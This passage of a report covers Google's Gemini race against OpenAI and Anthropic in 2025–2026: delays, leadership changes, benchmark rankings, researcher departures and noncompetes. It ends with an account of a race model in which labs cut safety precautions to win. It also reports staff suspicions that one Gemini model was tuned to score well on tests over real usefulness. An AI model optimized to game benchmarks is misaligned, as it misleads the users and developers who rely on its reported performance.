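In November 2025, the month the British government reopened the question of noncompetes, Google released Gemini 3 and briefly overtook its competitors. Google soon fell behind again as Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models, according to Cai, who interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development for Reuters. By spring 2026, Brin was telling staff to hurry, much as he had in his memo a year earlier.

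Google's lead was short, but it worried OpenAI, which declared a "code red" in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Google's managers had reportedly done the same over ChatGPT three years earlier. The race evidently put pressure on OpenAI as well as Google, even though OpenAI wasn't far behind.

### How far behind Google fell

The firm Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many companies and combines each model's results into one score, called the Intelligence Index. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's most recent full-sized model until that day, had a score of 30. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller and cheaper models, had a score of 41.

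The difference was much larger on Terminal-Bench 4, a test in which a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 59 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about 4 percent.

These scores exaggerate how far Google's researchers had fallen behind, because they compare an old Gemini model with a new one from OpenAI. Google hadn't released a model above the Flash class for more than seven months. But customers could only use the models Google had released, and Google's engineers could see the scores too.

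### The April town hall

In April 2026, after Anthropic had previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall. One person familiar with his remarks told Cai that he urged Google DeepMind to move faster. Two people said that over several months he had also urged important AI staff to commit fully to Gemini.

The town hall is better evidence of race pressure than Brin's presence in the office, because he asked for speed just as a competitor pulled ahead. It is weaker evidence about hours, because nobody has published his words and the account doesn't say that he repeated his advice about 60-hour weeks. He may have meant quicker decisions or earlier releases. Still, anyone who remembered the memo could easily have thought he was asking for longer days.

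Brin particularly wanted better coding, as he had in 2025. He also used his influence to steer resources toward recursive self-improvement, according to one of Cai's sources. In this process, which his memo had called a "takeoff", a model does some of the work of building its successor, the successor does more of it and does it better, and people eventually have little left to do. Most of this work involves writing code and running experiments, so a model that codes badly can't contribute much.

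This helps explain why Brin cared more about coding than about areas such as video generation, where Google's executives thought the company was already at the frontier. If AI speeds up AI research, a rival with a better coding model can also build its next model faster, making it harder each time for Google to catch up. If the effect is small, being behind in coding is an ordinary commercial problem. Brin's interest in self-improvement shows what he expected from the race, but Google had reason to catch up in coding either way, since companies pay for coding tools.

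The push was also awkward for Gemini's researchers, because Brin was asking them to work faster on technology that might eventually do much of their job.

### A flagship model two months late

By August 2026 Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months. Two sources told Cai that internal tests had shown the model still lagged behind rivals in coding and other areas. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* cited a Business Insider report that Google had delayed the flagship several times during the year. Both accounts can be true if Google moved the date in several steps.

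Four of Cai's sources blamed structural problems that had made Google fall behind in the first place:

- Google didn't have enough computing capacity. It needs its own AI chips, called TPUs, to train models, but its consumer products and business customers need them too.
- Gemini had many project leaders, and they disagreed. Two sources said that these disagreements and the shortage of chips left too few resources for areas that later proved critical, such as coding.
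- Google's bureaucracy made it slower to release models than smaller rivals. All four sources said this.

Google declined to comment on these claims. But Pichai had acknowledged a shortage of TPUs in July, when he told financial analysts that the company would keep expanding its infrastructure to relieve it. The engineers who told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritize coding gave a similar account, though some of them may have been among Cai's sources.

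Longer hours would have done little about any of this. They wouldn't have increased the supply of chips or settled arguments between project leaders, and researchers who stayed late might just have spent more time waiting for chips. Brin could do more by persuading managers to give chips to the coding teams than by persuading everyone on those teams to work another ten hours a week. But chips he steered toward self-improvement weren't available for other research, and an influential founder with his own priorities can add to the disagreements.

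The delay also shows that competition can slow a release. In 2024 Brin had argued that Google should release its models even if they made some embarrassing errors. Two years later Google held one back because it compared badly with rivals' models. Waiting was a reasonable response to competition, since a weak flagship could have damaged Google's reputation with customers and recruits. But a late model can be harder on staff than an early one, because they keep working past the original deadline while competitors may release something better.

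More than ten months passed between Gemini 3 and the first Gemini 4 model, while the average gap between earlier main releases was just under six months. Reuters didn't identify the delayed flagship. If it was the model Google later released as Gemini 4 Argon, the gap would still have been about eight months without the delay. The long gap fits the complaint about slow releases, although Google released several smaller updates in between.

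### The reorganization of 5 August 2026

Google changed Gemini's leadership while the flagship model was late. On 5 August, Kavukcuoglu took over daily control of Google DeepMind from Hassabis. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the change. According to the technology site KOCPC, Hassabis wrote on X that it would let him "focus on long-term strategy" and on speeding up scientific breakthroughs.

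Independent reporting supports Google's explanation. Constantin cited a report by the news site Semafor that Hassabis had been moving away from day-to-day management for a year. Two of Cai's sources said he had passed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the program began in 2023, and five said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. The August announcement therefore mostly formalized an existing arrangement. It can't have been simply a punishment for the late flagship, because Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of building it.

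But Google had also given Kavukcuoglu more power while it was trying to catch up. In June 2025 it had made him chief AI architect, with the task of putting Gemini into all its products. In *How Google's New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere*, a profile in The Information, Woo called him Google's "chief AI fixer" and said Brin turned to him when he needed something done in the AI unit. One of Cai's sources also said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's support. After August he had the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind.

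Most staff learned of the change when the public did. The next day Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting for the whole unit and assured people that their daily work would stay the same. They also made clear that the priority was to regain the lead. The two messages were hard to reconcile for anyone who didn't work on Gemini.

### Whether researchers lost freedom

Employees had reason to suspect that Google was reducing their freedom to choose what to work on. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's two original technical co-leads, left in the same reorganization to start a company. Three sources told Cai that some staff who reported to the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects, which made some people anxious. At the meeting on 6 August, the leaders also said that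 several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind to the main company.

Who gets chips matters more for research than the move of nontechnical teams, which doesn't itself restrict research. Senior leaders in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to reduce their tensions with DeepMind over TPUs, another source said. If the cloud division and Gemini both get more of a limited supply, less remains for other projects, even if no manager forbids them.

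Hassabis may have wanted to spend his time on science, as Google said, and his departure from daily management may still have left other scientists with less protection, as employees suspected. The best test would be whether the leaderless teams kept their chips and could still choose their own projects. If they did, the staff's fears were mostly wrong. Cai published her report a week after the announcement, which was too early to tell, and described more worry about cuts than actual cuts.

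A loss of freedom could also have causes other than race pressure. Google has gradually reduced DeepMind's independence since buying the laboratory in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, partly so that its AI could improve more products and earn more money. A large company will probably want a return on an expensive laboratory eventually, even without a rival. Competition with Anthropic and OpenAI better explains why Google made regaining the lead such an open priority in August 2026.

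### Brin's desk in a converted kitchen

A month later Business Insider reported that Brin was helping to direct Gemini from a former microkitchen (a small kitchen on an office floor) in Gradient Canopy, a Google building in Mountain View near the company's main headquarters. Brin, Kavukcuoglu and important members of the Gemini team had desks there. Google had placed teams that worked on Gemini's coding ability nearby, according to Fischer (2026) in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini*, a summary on the Brazilian news site Canaltech.

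Business Insider based its account on eight current and former employees, who said that Brin had gained influence over Gemini as pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic grew. KOCPC had also reported in August that Kavukcuoglu sat right next to Brin. Where people sit is easy to observe, but how much Brin decides is harder to establish, because someone who overhears his suggestion may not know what happened to it afterwards.

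Brin was already at Google when, according to Fischer's headline, he returned to "save" Gemini. He had worked with its researchers since 2023, so the change in 2026 was mainly in how close he sat to decision-makers and how much influence he had over them.

The arrangement has an ordinary explanation. Brin had recommended in his memo that people working on the same thing sit together. If disagreement and bureaucracy slowed Gemini down, a shared room was a sensible and easy response.

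It also made it harder for staff to treat Brin's requests as optional. In February 2025 a manager could read his memo and carry on as before, and coding apparently did go short of resources that year. In 2026 an engineer on a coding team worked a short walk from both Brin and the head of the unit. Even if Brin set no hours, people could notice who was still there in the evening. But no published account says that he or Kavukcuoglu kept track, and researchers in London were still far away.

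### Google returns to the top with Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the reorganization. It matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, which put Google back among the top three laboratories. It scored 57 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, 53 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Bloomberg reported, however, that some Google employees who had used Argon thought it did well on tests but was disappointing in practice, especially at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. Two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model for test scores at the expense of usefulness. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Google called it "inaccurate" to say that the model underperformed at coding. Brin's memo had warned about models that did well mainly on tests. A company that has trailed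 its rivals for most of a year has a strong incentive to produce such a model, because a high score is the quickest way to show that it has caught up.

Four weeks later, Google took first place on the index with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon also came second on a separate index for coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks largely on their own. It scored 59, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis noted that Google had historically done badly in this area.

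Carbon held first place overall for less than three weeks. By 18 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it, and Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Release date in 2026 | Gemini 4 model | Intelligence Index at release | Position |
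|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon | 53 (older version) | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Carbon | 59 | First |
| 18 November | Neon | 61 | Third |

The first score isn't comparable with the other two because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index on 27 October. On the new version, Carbon scored nine points more than Argon. By the time Neon came out, Carbon's score had risen from 59 to 60, so Neon was only one point ahead, but it cost about 17 percent less per task at standard prices. On the coding index, Opus 5.5's score had fallen from 62 to 58 since October, and Carbon's from 59 to 55. Neon scored 59, one point above both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and cost less than half as much per task as Fable.

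Arena ranks models by people's votes between two models' answers, and Google's models ranked higher there for conversation than for longer tasks. On 22 November, Carbon, Argon and Neon held the first three places in the text ranking, with 1,528, 1,520 and 1,512 points. In the ranking for agents, Fable 5.2 came first, Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh, according to *Gemini 4 models take the top three places on Arena's text ranking* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews. Argon's eleventh place fits the complaints from Google's staff, while Neon's second place suggests that Google soon fixed some of the problems.

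The differences at the top are small. When Argon first took the lead in the text ranking, it had 1,525 points and Opus 5.5 had 1,509. In the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that a person prefers the higher-rated model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points. With a 16-point difference, people would prefer Argon about 52 times in 100. A company can gain or lose first place through an improvement that most users would hardly notice, though its managers and staff may still care a great deal about the ranking.

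Brin's push may have contributed to the improvement in coding, since it came about five months before Argon and the teams near his desk were working on that problem. But Google also had two extra months for its flagship, and its engineers could see for themselves that coding was the weak point. The results don't show how much of the improvement was due to Brin and how much to decisions that Kavukcuoglu and others would have made without him.

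### Workload during the autumn releases

Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis' count, which apparently includes one called Hydrogen. Releasing models this quickly may have taken a very hard autumn of work, since each release needs testing, documentation and people on hand when something breaks. If the same people worked on all four, they had little time to recover from one before preparing the next.

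A burst of releases can have less dramatic explanations. Different teams can prepare different models, and a laboratory can develop several from one large training run. Google may also have had a lot of nearly finished work to release after more than seven months without a new full-sized model. A burst can therefore follow months of heavy work, and it doesn't show how many hours people worked while it lasted.

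Published accounts of the Gemini 4 releases cover scores, prices and access, but not working hours. The engineer who described 60-hour weeks to Nolan spoke in August, when the flagship was late and Google had not yet released any of the four models. That account is still the most specific public testimony about hours on Gemini in 2026, and it describes the months when Google was trying to catch up, before it briefly returned to first place.

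## From 2025 to 2026: who left, where they went, and why

In the summer of 2026, while Google's flagship model was late, several people who had led its AI research left. Four went to rivals and four others started a company. Less famous researchers were leaving too. Zeki Data found that Google DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, down from about 12 hired for each one lost three years earlier.

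### Seven weeks of departures

Noam Shazeer, a vice president of engineering and co-lead of Gemini, announced on 17 June that he was joining OpenAI. He had returned to Google two years earlier in the Character.AI deal. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) reports that he called leaving "a difficult decision" and gave no reason. Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began ten years earlier, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026).

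Two days later John Jumper said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He had led the work on AlphaFold and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, who responded to the announcement by publicly praising him, according to Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two other AlphaFold researchers, soon followed him to Anthropic.

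On 5 August, the day Hassabis gave up daily control of the unit, Jeff Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a startup, Discovery Loop. Dean had joined Google in 1999 as roughly its 30th employee. David Silver, who had worked on AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. His London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, Nolan reported.

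The public farewells are weak evidence of why people left. People who may want to work with former colleagues again have good reason to be polite, and some DeepMind staff have contracts that forbid them to criticize the company.

### Alphabet invests in Discovery Loop

Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop, the startup that Google's chief scientist, Dean, left to start. The day after he left, MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In* (2026) reported the planned investment. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion in a round led by the venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. Alphabet was among the other investors, but Dean didn't disclose how much it had contributed.

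Alphabet will share in the profits if Discovery Loop succeeds, but Google has lost the founders' working time. Alphabet's investment suggests that they left on good terms, as Cade Metz of the New York Times concluded in August. Metz thought Dean left for venture funding and the chance to run his own company, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press commentary. Dean could have wanted these even if he was happy at Google.

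Google lost four very experienced people to Discovery Loop, whose work overlaps with what Brin wanted from Gemini. The company is building AI to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and its agents had already run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its own models and infrastructure. Brin was reportedly steering resources to the same area, AI that improves itself.

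By December Discovery Loop had a team of 43. Dean wrote that they had the computing resources they needed and "freedom to build things quickly". This could be an implicit comparison with Google, his former employer, where employees had complained about a shortage of chips and slow decisions, though founders who are hiring often write such things. He also estimated that the team's productivity per person was at least ten times what its members had seen elsewhere, based on metrics he didn't name.

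### Barret Zoph comes back

Google was also recruiting. In late August it announced that Barret Zoph would return as a vice president of research, according to Ifeng's *Former OpenAI researcher Barret Zoph returns to Google* (2026, in Chinese). Zoph had joined Google Brain in 2016, then moved to OpenAI in 2022 and managed its post-training team. He later cofounded the startup Thinking Machines Lab and rejoined OpenAI in January 2026. A Google spokesperson said he would bring Gemini his experience in post-training and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

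Zoph's return shows that Google could still attract a senior researcher when its position was weak. But Axios had reported in June that he was leaving OpenAI, so Google may not have had to persuade him to quit. He had also changed employers four times in about four years, which makes him a doubtful replacement for people who had stayed at Google for decades.

### Zeki's count of hires and departures

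Zeki's August 2026 study, which used public information on 20,900 people, is better evidence of a general trend than the departures of a few well-known people. It covered research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers or executives. It may therefore not have counted Shazeer, Jumper or Dean, so their exits probably explain little of the change.

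In the second quarter of 2023, by Zeki's count, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to roughly 2 to 1, Nolan reported. Of those who left in the 12 months before the study, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

The laboratory was still growing, and slower hiring can lower the ratio as much as extra departures can. These figures for a laboratory of 1,000 researchers are invented.

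| | Hires in a year | Departures in a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 240 | 20 | 12 to 1 |
| Later, if only departures change | 240 | 120 | 2 to 1 |
| Later, if only hiring changes | 40 | 20 | 2 to 1 |
| Later, if both change | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 |

If only departures change, six times as many people leave as before. If only hiring changes, nobody is any keener to go.

Zeki found that DeepMind's research and engineering staff had grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022. If DeepMind kept growing at that rate with two hires for each departure, it would lose 27 of every 100 researchers each year and hire 54. With 12 hires for each departure, it would lose only two or three and hire about 30. Losing more than a quarter of its researchers every year seems high even for 2026, so DeepMind was probably hiring more slowly as well as losing more people.

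The starting date is another problem. DeepMind merged with Google Brain early in the quarter for which Zeki recorded the ratio of 12 to 1. Brain's researchers changed units then, and many presumably updated their online profiles. Nolan, reporting on the study, doesn't say whether Zeki counted them as new arrivals. If it did, the merger inflated that quarter's ratio and made the later fall look worse than it was. The final quarter also had at least a month left when Zeki compiled its data.

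### A smaller share of hiring in Europe

DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. This was the sharpest drop Zeki found for any major AI laboratory in any region. Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most from the decline.

If hiring in the region grew 2.6-fold over those three years, DeepMind could have hired as many people as before despite its smaller share. Zeki put the growth in research and engineering hiring across the industry at 23 percent a year, or 86 percent over three years. At that rate, DeepMind's hires in the region would have fallen by about 29 percent, a serious drop but much smaller than the fall in its share. Hiring in Europe may have grown faster than the average, since Anthropic and Mistral were expanding there.

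Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and multimodal systems, the main technologies behind Gemini. Specialists in these fields made up 19.2 percent of the people who left in the previous year and 15.6 percent of those who joined. But these are shares of two groups of different sizes. With two arrivals for each departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and 200 recruits would include about 31, a gain of 12. The number of specialists would fall only if DeepMind hired fewer than about 1.23 people for each one who left. Recruits may, however, have less experience than the people they replace.

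### SignalFire's retention figures

A year earlier, DeepMind had seemed good at keeping its staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that DeepMind had retained 78 percent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Of the four companies below, only Anthropic retained a higher share.

| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Retention of recent hires, 2025 (SignalFire) |
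|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 64% |

Zeki's ratios cover different periods. DeepMind's is for a quarter that included a very bad summer, while its rivals' are for all of 2025. A fair comparison would need DeepMind's ratio for 2025 or its rivals' ratios for the summer of 2026.

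Growth also inflates the ratio of hires to departures. Suppose two laboratories each lose 10 of every 100 employees a year. If one grows by 27 percent and the other by 152 percent, their ratios are 3.7 to 1 and about 16 to 1, although people are equally likely to leave either one. Anthropic's rapid expansion could therefore explain much of the difference between its ratio and DeepMind's.

SignalFire's retention rate doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out anyone DeepMind hired more than two years earlier. Silver, Jumper and Dean had all been there much longer. DeepMind could have kept most of its new recruits in 2025 while losing the people who remembered it as a research laboratory. Retention may also have worsened since then.

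The one clear weakness SignalFire found was DeepMind's loss of engineers to Anthropic. Almost 11 moved to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. DeepMind had many more employees who could leave, which probably accounts for part of the imbalance, but the ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic was similar, at 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's employees pointed to its intellectual debate, autonomy and flexible working arrangements, and its Claude models were popular with developers. Anthropic was attracting DeepMind's engineers well before Google's slump of 2026, so the slump can't fully explain the departures.

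### Money and frustration at being behind

Three current and two former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures in August 2026, including cash-heavy offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, the pre-IPO shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and falling morale. Long hours weren't among the main factors she listed, although other employees had complained to her that month about burnout.

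The destinations fit the financial explanation fairly well. The hope of a stock market listing could have drawn the 39 percent who went to Anthropic or OpenAI, and some of those who joined startups. That hope doesn't explain the 21 percent who went to Meta, whose shares were already publicly traded, but Meta could offer more cash.

Google's weak position probably mattered most to people who wanted to work on the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Google for most of 2026, and that summer's well-known departures came while Google's flagship model was late. But Meta wasn't ahead, so its recruits must have had other reasons. If frustration with Google's position was a major cause, fewer people should have left after Gemini 4 Carbon briefly took first place in October. Zeki collected its data too early to test this.

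According to Axios, researchers also consider whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly and in line with the researchers' own beliefs. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini in classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in London, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted supported seeking union recognition. They wanted an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

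Anthropic had rejected similar terms from the Pentagon, which could have made it more attractive to Google's critics. OpenAI had accepted them, so the issue can't explain a move there. None of the three AlphaFold researchers who went to Anthropic is known to have cited the Pentagon terms as a reason. The employees who wanted a union were trying to change Google from within, and some told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. The researchers whom rivals wanted most could more easily protest by leaving.

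### Less freedom as work concentrated on Gemini

A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, but "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the more research-minded staff were looking elsewhere. An unusually large number were starting companies and taking friends with them, as Silver and Dean did in 2026. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to found the startup Reflection AI.

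The AlphaFold team's history fits this account. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper during the previous year. Some moved to projects related to Gemini, but many continued to do science, working on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

Zeki calculated that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so the losses work out at about 11 percent a year over five years, which isn't remarkable in an industry where people change jobs often. The departure of the team's leader and two colleagues within weeks is better evidence that something had changed in 2026.

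Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining ground in machine learning for science and in robotics, while language-model specialists were more common among leavers than among recruits. If researchers were leaving mainly because Gemini had crowded out science, DeepMind should have been losing scientists and gaining language-model specialists. Zeki's findings fit better with rivals recruiting the people they needed for their own models. They don't disprove the employees' accounts, because a scientist whom DeepMind had moved to Gemini might appear in the data as a language-model specialist.

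Pressure from the race is a reasonable explanation for the loss of freedom, because Google concentrated on Gemini to catch up. Google also wanted to earn more from AI. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC, quoted in The Week, connected the August reorganization to Google's plan to spend $205 billion that year while investors were watching technology companies' costs closely.

### The 2025 limits on publishing

DeepMind also made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it especially hard to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing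 to the wider field.

Researchers build their reputations on papers, which show other laboratories and universities what they can do. A researcher who can't publish for six months may see another group announce the same result first. By the time the paper appears, Google may also have replaced the model it describes, since the company had been releasing new main Gemini models about every six months. Unpublished results are harder to use in a job application, so the limits on publishing could have made researchers less visible to rivals as well as less satisfied.

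Google adopted limits on publishing to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, which makes the limits unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. DeepMind could still have published such work in full, and many of its researchers wanted to. OpenAI's use of the Transformer paper helps explain why managers changed their minds.

It is less certain that the limits drove people away. Hurd said that DeepMind's hiring and retention deteriorated as it tightened the rules, but over the same period Google was concentrating on Gemini and Meta was making enormous offers. Nolan gave ratios only for the first and last quarters, so they don't show whether the decline accelerated after the new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep much of their work on new models secret, so a researcher who left for either might have gained money or influence but hardly complete freedom to publish. The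 limits may better explain moves to universities and startups, although startups also keep some work secret.

### Whether noncompetes slowed anyone

At least 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's study went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. This suggests that the noncompetes in London didn't keep everyone away from rivals, but the firm's published results don't separate London from California, and most of those people may have worked where noncompetes are void. The real share could also be higher, because anyone still serving a long noncompete in August 2026 wouldn't yet have appeared at a rival.

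SignalFire's figures also suggest that an employer can keep people without noncompete agreements. Anthropic, based in California, retained slightly more of its recent hires than DeepMind did. OpenAI, also in California, retained far fewer, so the law on noncompetes can't be the main reason for the differences in retention.

The named departures offer a few clues about waiting times:

- Dean, who had led Google Brain in California, announced his departure on 5 August and founded Discovery Loop the same month. The team began building its systems within days. Alphabet was investing in the company, so it had little reason to delay him even if Californian law had allowed it.
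- Shazeer, whose previous company was also in California, announced his move to OpenAI on 17 June but gave no starting date.
- Jumper worked for DeepMind in London when he won the Nobel Prize. He announced his move on 19 June and said he would take some time to recharge before starting at Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.
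- Silver left during 2026 and was running a well-funded AI company in London by August. If he had a noncompete of a year, it either didn't cover his new work or Google chose not to enforce it.

Jumper's break could have been garden leave, a noncompete or a rest after nearly nine years. Nobody outside the companies can tell which without knowing his contract terms and starting date. Silver's case suggests that a senior researcher in London could start a company fairly quickly, but Google may treat a founder who plans unusual research differently from an engineer who wants to join OpenAI. Famous people can also negotiate exceptions, and their new employers can wait for them.

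Even exact dates for these few people wouldn't establish the effect of noncompetes. A useful comparison would measure the months between leaving DeepMind and joining a competitor for dozens of engineers with similar jobs in each office. Online profiles could supply some of those dates. They probably wouldn't show garden leave, but a six-month noncompete after it should appear as a gap.

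## How Google compares with other AI laboratories, and whether the pressure reached safety work

Researchers who left Google DeepMind for another leading laboratory probably didn't get shorter hours. Wired reported in June 2025 that many OpenAI employees were working about 80 hours a week, and that the company would largely close for a week so they could rest. That October, people at Anthropic and Microsoft told The Wall Street Journal about work of much the same intensity as Sewak described at DeepMind. Reporters look for extreme cases, and nobody has published average hours for each company, so these accounts don't show which laboratory has the longest hours. But they make it unlikely that the long hours on Gemini came mainly from something peculiar to Google.

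Brin's memo was unusual because a founder put a specific number of hours in writing, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has been much blunter. In November 2022 he gave employees of Twitter, which xAI later bought, about a day to commit to long hours "at high intensity" or leave with severance pay. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had told the staff who train its chatbot to install software that tracked their activity. Brin only recommended 60 hours, and there is no sign that anyone at Google tracked whether employees worked them.

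### Other ways to keep researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have their main offices in California, so they can't use noncompetes to hold most of their researchers. DeepMind's noncompetes in London are therefore Google's most distinctive practice, but Google can use them mainly because it bought a British laboratory years before the race began.

Two of Google's rivals made leaving difficult in other ways. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing vested stock. It dropped the demand after Vox reported on the practice in May 2024. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking trade secrets before he joined OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order affected Li much as a noncompete would have, although he lived in a state that bans such agreements.

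Retention pay was common too. The Verge reported that in August 2025 OpenAI gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses of between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars. That December, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months for their first stock to vest. Google had also shortened some vesting schedules.

Anthropic was the main exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the summer of 2025 that the company wouldn't match Meta's offers to individual employees, because paying people at the same level differently would be unfair. Anthropic's shares were rising quickly in value, which gave its employees a financial reason to stay even without a special grant.

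### Hedge funds did it first

Finance firms paid employees to wait between jobs well before the AI race. Hedge funds and trading firms commonly keep departing traders away from competitors for six months to two years, often on base salary. In 1996 the Court of Appeal in London let Credit Suisse's asset management business enforce restrictions on a group of departing fund managers, in addition to the garden leave they had already served.

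These firms have much the same reason as Google for the restrictions. A trading strategy makes less money once competitors copy it, and a trader who leaves can take the idea along without taking any documents. After six months or a year, the market has often changed enough that the secret is worth little. DeepMind's usual six months would seem ordinary or even short to a trader in London.

Hedge funds impose longer noncompetes without any race to AGI, which makes it harder to see Google's as a product of race pressure. But the same wait may set an AI researcher back more than a trader, because AI methods change so quickly.

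### A model of race pressure

Long hours and retention pay mostly matter to Google and its staff, but race pressure would matter to everyone else if it also made Google less careful with its models. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from the University of Oxford, gives the best-known theory of how this could happen.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

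A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only if it sets its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety to Δ/e, unless its lead is so large that it can stay ahead with total safety.

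With enmity at 0.5, a leader who is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. When the lead is small, the second team is tempted to cut safety because a small cut would be enough to win. The leader knows this and cuts first. A team far behind isn't tempted in this way, so it doesn't pose the same threat to the leader.

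Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

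Google's situation in 2026 was closest to the last column. Public rankings compared the laboratories' models within days of each release, and researchers who changed jobs knew a good deal about their old employer's position. But the rankings left out stronger models that the laboratories hadn't released.

### What the model leaves out

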